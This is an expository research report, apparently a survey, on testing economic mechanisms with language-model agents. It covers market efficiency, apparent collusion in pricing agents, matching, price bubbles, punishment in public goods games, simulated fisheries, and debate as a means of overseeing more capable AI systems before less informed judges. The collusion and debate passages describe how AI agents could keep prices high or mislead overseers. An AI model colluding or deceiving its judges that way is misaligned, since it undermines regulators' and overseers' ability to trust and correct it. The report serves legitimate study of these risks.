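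As Bergstrom notes, the simulated market is efficient only when traders are barred from trading at a loss. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, the prompt forbids such trades, but the software would accept them. An experimenter should therefore run two groups of random traders, one with the restriction and one without, to find out how much of the market's efficiency depends on the models obeying the prompt.

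Neither that study nor Chupilkin's reports a random-trader control. If random traders would do about as well in the 300-step market as they did in Gode and Sunder's, then GPT-5.4's deliberate trading realised less of the available gains than random trading would have. Random traders probably would do about as well, since their offers jump by large amounts and quickly close the gap between bids and asks, but this needs a test in the same program. A figure from the literature would not be enough, because *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated Gode and Sunder's results and found that they depend crucially on a detail of the trading protocol that earlier readers had missed.

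Efficiency in this market therefore mainly measures the rules, and prices are more informative about the traders. Bergstrom points out that human prices vary much less on later trading days than on the first, while the random traders' prices vary as much on the last day as on the first because these programs don't learn. By that standard, the fall in GPT-5.4 mini's price dispersion from 27.6 to 11.7 is better evidence of skill than its 91% efficiency.

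Sunder (2023) writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that some market outcomes are robust to the traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it. Bergstrom gives the example of a market in which traders can buy a good in one season and store it for the next. People reach efficient outcomes after a few rounds, but random traders would not, because a trade can be profitable for both parties and still waste the good in the wrong season. A new mechanism may therefore still work even if random players do badly under it, but its success will depend on who uses it.

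### High prices before any collusion

The double auction results are also relevant to claims that language models collude. Sellers collude when they work together to keep prices up, and a regulator who supervises pricing agents would like to detect this from prices alone. According to *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, some researchers treat prices above the competitive level and repeated undercutting by only one cent as evidence of collusion. Both patterns appeared in the paper's own markets, although nobody had invited the traders to collude. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average price was between $2.18 and $2.26 in every round after the first. GPT-5.4 mini's average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13.

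With GPT-5.4 mini, impatient buyers are a simpler explanation for the higher price than collusion. Its sellers lowered their offers by a cent at a time, while its buyers raised theirs by much larger amounts. This can raise the price without any understanding between the sellers. Across the three models, both buyers and sellers used one-cent steps, which is also hard to reconcile with a sellers' cartel.

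Human markets can mislead in the same way. In Smith's fourth market, every seller had a cost of $3.10 and there were more sellers than the buyers needed. Prices should have fallen to $3.10, but they settled about 20 cents higher and stayed up even after Smith reduced demand. He wrote that the sellers had "presented a solid front". When he repeated the market with cash payments, including about 5 cents per period for making a trade, every trade was at $3.10 by the third period. The sellers had apparently held out because a sale at cost earned them nothing, and the small payment gave them a reason to trade at that price.

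A high price is evidence of collusion only if it exceeds what the same models charge when they cannot collude. Suppose the competitive price is $2.00 and sellers with a private chat channel charge $2.25. If the same sellers charge $2.13 without the channel, only 12 cents of the 25-cent markup over the competitive price can be attributed to the channel.

Removing the communication channel may not be enough to rule out collusion in the baseline. The traders in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* met for five rounds and saw every past offer, so they could have learned to keep prices high without communicating. The study shows that high prices have other possible causes, but its traders may still have colluded. A stricter baseline would use single-round markets, with new sellers each time and no record of rivals' past prices. Sellers could not then reward or punish rivals later, so any price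 still above the competitive level would have to come from how the models bargain.

### Matching without prices

Many oversight and cooperation mechanisms assign tasks, reviewers or places without prices. Economists call such rules matching mechanisms and have tested several on people. The best known is deferred acceptance. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are applying to three schools, North, South and West, which have one place each. Ana prefers South to North, Ben and Cleo prefer North to South, and all three like West least. North ranks Ana first, then Cleo, then Ben. South ranks Ben first, then Ana, then Cleo.

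Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the best applicant it has seen. North keeps Cleo and turns Ben away. Ben applies to South, which drops Ana for him. Ana applies to North, which drops Cleo for her. South prefers Ben to Cleo, so Cleo ends up at West. The result is stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to their current match. Ana and Ben would both gain by swapping, but Cleo would then have a complaint, because North ranks Cleo above Ben.

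Another mechanism, top trading cycles, carries out the swap despite the complaint. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance carries it out if Cleo has agreed in advance to waive a claim that cannot get Cleo a better place. Students can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under this mechanism, but never under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles, which are therefore called strategy-proof.

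In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) used language models as delegates to compare matching mechanisms with free negotiation. They described the one-to-one markets as job placement, high-school admission or nursery allocation. The mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient matches than negotiation. The models also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version.

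This result is more encouraging than the one from the double auction, where most of the models did worse than people. A user whose delegate takes part in deferred acceptance wants it to report truthfully. But a designer who uses the models as stand-ins for parents choosing schools would underestimate how many families misreport.

It is less clear why the models are truthful. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but it did not always elicit more truth-telling than the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, which is not. So the models may report honestly out of a general habit, rather than because they have worked out that it is in their interest. People also report truthfully at high rates under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, so the comparison doesn't establish which explanation is right. An experimenter could test for a habit with a mechanism under which honest reporting clearly leaves a participant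 worse off. A delegate that still reports honestly under such a mechanism will serve its user badly, although a regulator might welcome its honesty.

A match with human data on one measure can also hide a difference on another. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeats a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter in which consumers buy from better-informed experts. Participation was generally higher among the models than among people, often close to 100%. That looks like a healthier market, but trade was concentrated on fewer experts. Expert models with the goal of promoting efficiency often lost money, although they could have earned zero by staying out.

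### Asset markets and their bubbles

Asset markets are a harder test, because the result to reproduce is a human failure. People in these markets tend to produce large price bubbles, but the six models that Henning and Camerer described did not. The original paper, by Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, gives the design. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal chance, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 rounds the experimenter buys back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share at that price earns as much as cash, and nobody should pay more.

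Each market contained 20 copies of one model. The mean squared difference between price and value was 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.8 for GPT-4o and 26.4 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six. For the average human price it was 429.8, a typical error of about 21 units on an asset worth 14. But Gemini 1.5 Pro's prices fell well below 14, which rational traders should not allow, and human prices had not fallen that far below. Measured only by the size of its error, Gemini would have seemed more rational than Grok-2, whose market had a small bubble and crash like those in human markets. When markets mixed all six models, prices stayed near the value in two runs out of three and formed a bubble in the third.

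These were models from 2024 and earlier, and the conclusion that language models do not form bubbles has not held up. The newer evidence comes from markets in which participants forecast prices and do not trade. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, put six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through 50 periods of such an experiment. Software sets each period's price from their average forecast *f*, apart from a little random noise:

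positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (*f* + 3)
negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − *f*).

Both rules give a price of 60 when everyone forecasts 60. If the average forecast is mistakenly 80, the first rule (positive feedback) gives a price of 79, close to the forecast, while the second (negative feedback) gives 41, far below it. Positive feedback resembles a stock market, where people buy because they expect prices to rise, and negative feedback resembles a crop market, where farmers plant more when they expect high prices. As with people, the models' prices converged quickly under negative feedback and slowly under positive feedback, provided the models could see their reasoning from at least three earlier periods and the experimenters set a high degree of randomness in their replies. The models' strategies varied less than people's.

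This is a better test of models as stand-ins for human participants than a single market, because it shows whether they reproduce the effect of changing the rule. A model can match one human average by accident, but it is less likely to match the difference between two conditions that way.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through a related forecasting experiment with positive feedback, first done with people in 2008. The value was again 60, but forecasters had to predict the price two periods ahead, did not know the price formula, and could give forecasts as high as 1,000. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table gives results for the human participants, the five models that formed bubbles, and three of the ten that never did.

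| Forecasters | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average overpricing, as a multiple of the value | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 2.40 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 3.25 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 2.12 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 1.42 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 6.17 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 6.08 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
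| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 0.00 | – | – |

Whether a model can stand in for people in this market seems to depend on its ability. The weakest models could not extrapolate a trend well enough to inflate a bubble, and some of the strongest calculated the value and forecast 60. The models in between produced the bubbles. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its bubbles disappeared. A model that resembles people in this market may therefore do so because its ability is limited, and its successor may not resemble them.

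Saxena and colleagues judge Qwen3-14B the closest to people, and closer than the theory of rational expectations, under which forecasts are correct on average. But price bubbles in its markets grew more than twice as fast as in human markets and took much longer to collapse. A regulator who used the model to test a rule that halts trading when prices rise too fast would get the wrong answer about timing. Choosing the best match out of 15 models is also risky, because one of them was likely to come fairly close on some measures by chance. The experimenter should test the chosen model on another experiment with known results that wasn't used to choose it.

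A model's behaviour among its own copies also does not predict how it will behave among other models. Saxena and colleagues put six different models into one market, only two of which formed bubbles among their own copies. Bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs. They also placed a single Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini began by forecasting 60 and, when this scored poorly, switched to following the trend by predicting what the other forecasters would do. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen models, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini in the same position earned 320, and its presence made the bubbles grow more slowly. The check on known results should therefore use the same mixture of participants as the main experiment. If the new mechanism will bring together models from three developers, three separate checks on uniform groups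 are not enough.

### When the model knows the experiment

Experiments with well-known human results may appear in a model's training text. Saxena and colleagues gave each model the instructions and asked it to identify the study. Four models, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1, identified the experiment and stated its main result, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stated only the result. None correctly stated how high the human bubble had risen. Qwen3-14B and the other smaller models showed no sign of recognising the experiment. During play, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions.

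The researchers conclude that such knowledge did not drive their main results, since no model reproduced the human price path and most were far from it. This rules out simple copying but not subtler help, and Gemini's knowledge of the formula probably contributed to its profits. They also point out that although o3 formed bubbles as people did, it is a doubtful stand-in for them because it recognized the experiment.

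An experimenter can reduce the problem by changing the numbers and the story while keeping the structure. In Smith's market, adding $1.37 to every value and cost moves the equilibrium from $2.00 to $3.37 and leaves all the gains from trade unchanged. If a model's prices still drift towards $2.00, this shows that it is relying on its memory of the original experiment. In the forecasting market, changing the dividend from 3 to 4 raises the value from 60 to 80.

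The audit game can be checked in the same way. In Rauhut and Junker's inspection experiment, people stole less and inspected less when the fine was larger. Multiplying all the payoffs by three gives a gain from theft of 15, an inspection cost of 15, a reward of 30 for a successful inspection, and fines of 18 and 75, and leaves the predicted rates unchanged. The experimenter can run this version with the models and software meant for the new audit rule, and add a group of players who choose at random. Models standing in for people should also steal less and inspect less when the fine rises. Target models need not, but if they differ from people here, the experimenter will know before the main experiment that a surprising result under the new rule may have little to do with the rule.

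## Testing mechanisms for cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish play leaves both players worse off than cooperation would, is the usual social dilemma for two players. The usual version for groups is the public goods game. In a typical public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed token returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.6 to the group. A player who contributes *g* tokens earns

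20 − *g* + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions).

A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token they contribute, whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about their own tokens contributes nothing. If all four players do this, each ends up with 20 tokens, whereas if all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32.

### How punishment changes the best choice

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) added a second stage to this game. After seeing what everyone had contributed, players could assign punishment points to one another. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first two points against the same player cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

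Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. If each contributor assigns one point, the free rider keeps 70% of this, or 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. A player who expects three points therefore earns more by contributing.

However, punishing costs a token and brings the punisher nothing in the last round. Selfish players will not punish in that round, so the threat of punishment is not credible and nobody contributes. Since nothing in the last round depends on what happened before it, the same reasoning applies to the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. If everyone is selfish and knows that the others are too, the punishment option should make no difference.

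Punishment also destroys tokens, as the group totals show.

| One round | Each contributor | Free rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |
| Three contribute, no punishment | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Three contribute and each assigns one point | 23 | 30.8 | 99.8 |
| Everyone contributes | 32 | – | 128 |

The punishment costs the group 16.2 tokens. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group gains 12 tokens per round and recovers the cost after two rounds. If the game ends first, punishment has made the group poorer. An experimenter who measures only contributions would miss this loss, so the outcome measure should be earnings minus both the fines and the cost of imposing them.

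### When punishment helps people

Fehr and Gächter ran their game with 112 students. "Partners" stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while "strangers" joined a new random group each round. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between sessions.

| Groups | Punishment possible | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
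| Partners | no | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Partners | yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Strangers | no | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Strangers | yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |

The theory that players are selfish fails badly here. People punished others even when they would never meet them again, and they punished more the further someone's contribution fell below the average of the others. Researchers call this altruistic punishment, as in the title of *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). Fehr and Gächter think anger at free riders drives it. The evidence from strangers comes from only three independent sessions, but contributions at least doubled in each.

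Without punishment, contributions fell from round to round, as they do in most such experiments. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, in which many people are willing to contribute if others do, but somewhat less than the others.

Punishment took longer to raise earnings. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round, but strangers only from the ninth. By the last round, punishment raised earnings by about 20% for partners and 10% for strangers. If the experiment with strangers had stopped after five rounds, it would have shown that punishment raises contributions but lowers earnings.

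Later studies had conflicting results on whether punishment is worth its cost. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, suspected that the answer depends on the setting, so they varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds, and whether players could chat. They ran 360 conditions with 7,100 people, matching each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical game that didn't. Their efficiency measure is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything. On this scale, the round in the example scores (99.8 − 80)/48 = 0.41 with punishment and 0.75 without it.

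In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, which covered 20 new settings with 8 to 12 repetitions each, efficiency was 0.72 without punishment and 0.68 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied far more between individual settings. In the worst of the 20, punishment reduced efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40, and in the best it raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81. These extremes exaggerate the true range because the estimates are noisy, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all the variation.

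Communication between players was by far the best predictor of how well groups did with punishment. Longer games made punishment more useful only when players could chat, perhaps because they could then agree on what they expected of each other. The damage done per token spent on punishment hardly helped to predict the outcome. A statistical model fitted to the first wave explained 53% of the variation in the new settings, while the average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%. Designers should therefore not rely on expert judgement about whether a sanction will help. If deployed agents will be able to exchange messages, the test should allow messages too.

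### Models in a shared fishery

Experimenters have mostly tested groups of language models on a related dilemma, in which players take from a common resource instead of giving to one. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The agents can take 10 tons each per month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the third catch empties the lake.

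Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios. Most of the other models exhausted the resource within a month or two. When the researchers added a newcomer instructed to pursue only its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3% and the average total catch per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8 tons.

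Adding one sentence to the prompt clearly improved survival in GovSim. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the sentence told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues describe this as moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. But the sentence also gives agents the sustainable amount, so they don't have to calculate it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could add a condition that states the amount without mentioning what happens if everyone exceeds it. GovSim had no human players, so its survival rates show differences between models and prompts but not whether people would have done better.

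Newer models manage shared resources better than older ones when all agents have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only one of six models, o4-mini, exhausted the resource before the twelfth round under equal power. When one agent had more power than the rest, survival depended mainly on how much that agent took (a correlation of −0.93 across six models) and only weakly on how well the model reasoned about the resource. Giving one agent more power creates the risk that it will take too much, and the severity of that risk depends on which model is in that position.

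An experimenter should calculate whether anyone could have prevented a collapse before blaming the agents for it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates whether a single planner controlling the resource could have sustained it. The same question matters for Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), in which agents write their own laws. In this version of the fishery, each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. Agents propose laws as short programs, which can cap catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or exile a member. Software tests each law and previews its effects for voters, and the law takes effect if a majority approves it.

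In one scenario, the lake can yield 50 units per round, more than the 35 the agents need. In another, the yield shrinks to 28, enough for only four agents. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each in every condition.

| Condition | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|
| Enough fish, no laws | 52.5% |
| Enough fish, laws | 75.0% |
| Too few fish, no laws | 0% |
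| Too few fish, laws | 2.5% |
| Too few fish, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, one agent can enact laws alone | 15.0% |
| Too few fish, laws and a treasury of 100 units | 27.5% |

Law-making appears to have helped when there were enough fish, but the evidence is weak. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made, and it was positive for only five of the eight models.

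The two 27.5% success rates also reflect very different outcomes, because a run counts as successful if nobody starves, even if the group exiles members. All eleven successful runs with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five. Across all runs, an average of 0.82 agents remained at the end with extended reasoning and 1.40 with the treasury. As with punishment among people, an outcome measure has to include the harm that the remedy does to members.

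The agents often proposed laws that exiled a member but rarely passed them. To find out why, Rehm took one such law and changed how the ballot presented it. The law received 8% of votes when the preview named a member who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named no one. The gap remained when voters were shown the full program. On another fixed ballot, adding one sentence could raise the share of agents approving their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Huynh and colleagues found that switching the prompt between English and Vietnamese sometimes changed cooperation as much as switching models did.

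Rehm's votes therefore don't show whether these models are willing to sacrifice a member. The ballot's contents are part of the mechanism, so a designer can fix them, but the added sentences are part of the prompt, and a user might change them. Rehm had no human voters. People might also find it easier to approve an exile when they don't know whom it will affect.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

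Punishment leaves the underlying game unchanged and relies on players being willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish others. The four mechanisms in *CoopEval*, introduced in the first section, do not require this sacrifice. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0.

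- **Contract.** Suppose the players agree that a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.
- **Mediator.** Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate their decision to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns more (2 instead of 1) if the other player also delegates.
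- **Repetition.** Suppose another round follows with probability δ and both players stop cooperating for good after any defection. Cooperating earns 2/(1 − δ) in total and defecting earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation pays only if δ is at least one half.
- **Reputation.** A partner's record of defection is ambiguous, because the partner may have been punishing a defector. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also let players see the histories of their partners' earlier partners.

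These calculations suggest why contracts and mediation worked best among the models. Under this contract, a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do, and delegating to this mediator never leaves a player worse off than defecting. Repetition and reputation work only if players expect others to reward cooperation, and those expectations are harder to form when co-players keep changing.

Contracts also have a welfare advantage over punishment, because they transfer tokens between players instead of destroying them. In the public goods game, suppose players agree to pay 0.7 for every token they withhold, shared equally among the other three. Withholding a token then gains a player 0.6 but costs 0.7, so everyone does best to contribute. If one player withholds everything anyway, they pay 14 and earn 30 instead of 44, while the group total stays at 116. However, someone has to enforce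 the contract, and neither calculation includes the cost of doing so.

*CoopEval* isolates the effect of the mechanisms fairly well. The same models always defected in the unmodified games, so the cooperation came from the added rules. Results still varied by model, and the Gemini 3 models performed best overall. The cooperation also didn't depend on a prompt asking for kindness, since the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest. When the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common, cooperation increased. All the players were models, so the mechanisms might rank differently with human players. Tewolde and colleagues cite evidence that people judge others mainly by their past actions and give less weight to whom those actions affected, so reputation could work differently among people.

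### How much is due to the rules

In Chupilkin's *Artificial Institutions*, every model traded under every rule, so the effects of the mechanism and the model can be roughly compared. The gap in efficiency between the call market and bargaining, described in the first section, was 32 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of the four models, averaged over the five rules, was 24 points, from 81% for GPT-5 to 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a standard decomposition of the variance among the 20 combinations of rule and model, the trading rule alone accounts for about 32%, the model alone for 22%, and particular combinations of the two for 46%. The last share includes chance variation, since each combination had only ten markets.

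The large third share reflects reversals like that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the best of the four models in bargaining and by far the worst in the double auction. The effect of the prompt is harder to separate from that of the trading rule, because each rule needs its own instructions. Some of the rule's apparent effect may come from how clearly the instructions explained each task. An experimenter could check this by testing several versions of the instructions for each rule.

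Bargaining produced prices closer to the competitive level than any other rule did, so it would have looked best if judged by prices alone. But it also wasted the most gains, because many pairs who could have gained from trading didn't trade. The experiment had no human group.

### What agents should know about each other

A designer also has to decide what participants may learn about each other. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such disclosure on ten models in three settings. In the auction setting, three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. The software matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest bid with the next lowest ask, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In a standard double auction, by contrast, traders can see and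 improve on each other's offers.

The experiment had three disclosure treatments. Under the least disclosure, each agent knew only its own value or cost. Under coarse disclosure, every agent also saw how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, every agent saw everyone's exact value or cost. The table gives the share of the available gains that five of the models realised in 30 markets.

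| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered the gains of nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and these pairs would have realised more than 99% of the gains if they had traded. But sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many pairs did not trade.

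Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If both know this, any price between 40 and 80 is an equilibrium if both name it. But if the buyer bids 50 in the hope of a bargain and the seller asks for 70, they do not trade and neither earns anything. The losses were largest in markets with wide gaps between values and costs, where the range of possible prices was widest. A designer might be able to keep full disclosure by announcing a suggested price, although the study did not test this.

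In the other settings, the effect of disclosure depended more on the model. When two agents exchanged resources, moving from coarse to full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten resources instead of two, good exchanges were harder to find, and full disclosure helped nine of the ten models. In four-message bargaining over a single good, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but made the agreements much more unequal.

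Exact information also helped a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed an exchange both agents could accept or reject. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum gain, whereas agents negotiating directly did better with coarse information. But unlike the agents, the mediator was instructed to maximise the total gain, so the comparison doesn't show that the difference came from who received the information.

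The main treatments differed only in what information was disclosed, so the disclosure rule caused the differences in results. The size of these differences depends on the model. The differences also depend on a prompt that told each agent to maximise its own payoff, and on a setting that limited the models to little reasoning. The study had no human participants, but Cox and Sadiraj describe a related result in which people in double auctions had more trouble reaching equilibrium when they could see each other's values.

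### Groups of people and models

As in the forecasting markets of the previous section, results from uniform groups may not predict how a mixed group will behave. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained from full disclosure in auctions among its own copies, but in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions with two different models, every combination that included Gemini did worse under full disclosure. Groups of people and models could be even harder to predict, because people respond to what others contribute and may respond differently when the contributor is a program.

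An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each person in the public goods game starts by contributing 10 tokens and then gives 90% of what the other three gave on average in the previous round. In a group of four people, contributions shrink to 3.9 tokens by the tenth round. Now replace one person with a model that always contributes 20. If the people last gave *h* tokens each, they now give

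0.9 × (2*h* + 20)/3 = 0.6*h* + 6,

which rises towards 15. Averaging the results of an all-human group (3.9) and an all-model group (20) in proportion would predict 7.9 tokens per member in the tenth round. The mixed group would in fact contribute 16.2. If the model always contributed nothing, it would drag the people down to almost zero by the tenth round.

This assumes that people treat the model's contributions like a person's. They may not, since Henning and Camerer cite studies in which people felt less guilt about exploiting AI. If the people in the example responded only to each other, their contributions would fall to 3.9 as before, and they would partly free-ride on the model. Finding out which happens requires testing people and models in the same group.

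The experimenter can tell some groups which member is the model and tell others, truthfully, that one member is a program without saying which. The model behaves the same way in both conditions, so a difference between them comes from knowing who the model is. Another condition could use a program that replays an earlier human participant's contributions. If people also give less to this program once they know which member it is, they are reacting to the label rather than to anything unusual in how the model plays.

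Punishment should be tested separately in mixed groups. People may be less angry at a program that contributes nothing and so let it free ride. Or they may pay to punish a model whose instructions give it no reason to avoid losing tokens, so the fines cost the group money without deterring the model. The experimenter should also report the people's earnings separately, because the model's tokens benefit someone only if the model is a delegate whose user receives them. In the example with the generous model, each person ends up earning about 31 tokens per round and the model earns 26.

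## Testing mechanisms for oversight

In the cooperation games of the previous section, players could see what the others had contributed. An overseer usually knows less than the agent it oversees, and learning more takes time or money. The inspection game accounts for this, but its audits uncover most violations, which makes the missing knowledge look easy to get. But someone who checks a long proof or a security review may read every line and still not know whether it is correct.

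Debate gives an overseer a second expert whose interests oppose the first one's. Liability and verifiability rules limit how far a better-informed seller can exploit a customer. A supervisor of pricing software can log each decision, block it or ask for a new one. Researchers have tested all of these mechanisms in experiments with people, language models or both.

### Debate before a less informed judge

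Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate should reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theoretical result that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be far too hard for such a judge to solve alone. The result does not show how close real debaters and judges come to optimal play.

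Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created a knowledge gap between debaters and judges with science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Two debaters read a story and defended opposite answers to a hard question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified, and could end the debate after any round. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the debaters and advisers came from New York University's debate team, and in some sessions GPT-4 took their place.

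*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used similar stories with language models as the debaters. In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and software submitted the version it rated most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21. They also measured how well judges did without any help.

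| Debaters or adviser | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the whole story get about 90% of such questions right, so judges in the best debates were almost as accurate. In the second experiment, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. That trend matters more to a designer than any single figure. The first experiment is less well controlled. The researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began, and GPT-4 a month later, so the conditions also differ in who took part and how much practice they had.

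Withholding a story from the judge simulates an overseer who lacks information, but future overseers may lack ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore added tasks such as mathematics and logic, where judge and debaters see the same question. Weaker language models stood in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy, in which an adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time, on every task. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks the benefit was small or absent, and the weakest judge did worse with debate than alone. The researchers acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, so a debate experiment should always include judges who get no help.

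They also tested cases where the adviser or one debater argued for the answer it thought correct, as a deployed system usually would. Judges with a single adviser believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debates, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

### Judges with opinions and debaters in training

Overseers often have opinions about what they are judging, unlike readers of an unknown story. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that human judges may keep their existing beliefs, or defer too much to a system that seems to know more than they do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people who already had beliefs about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image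 molecules). About half of the 507 participants began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. In the basic condition, each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

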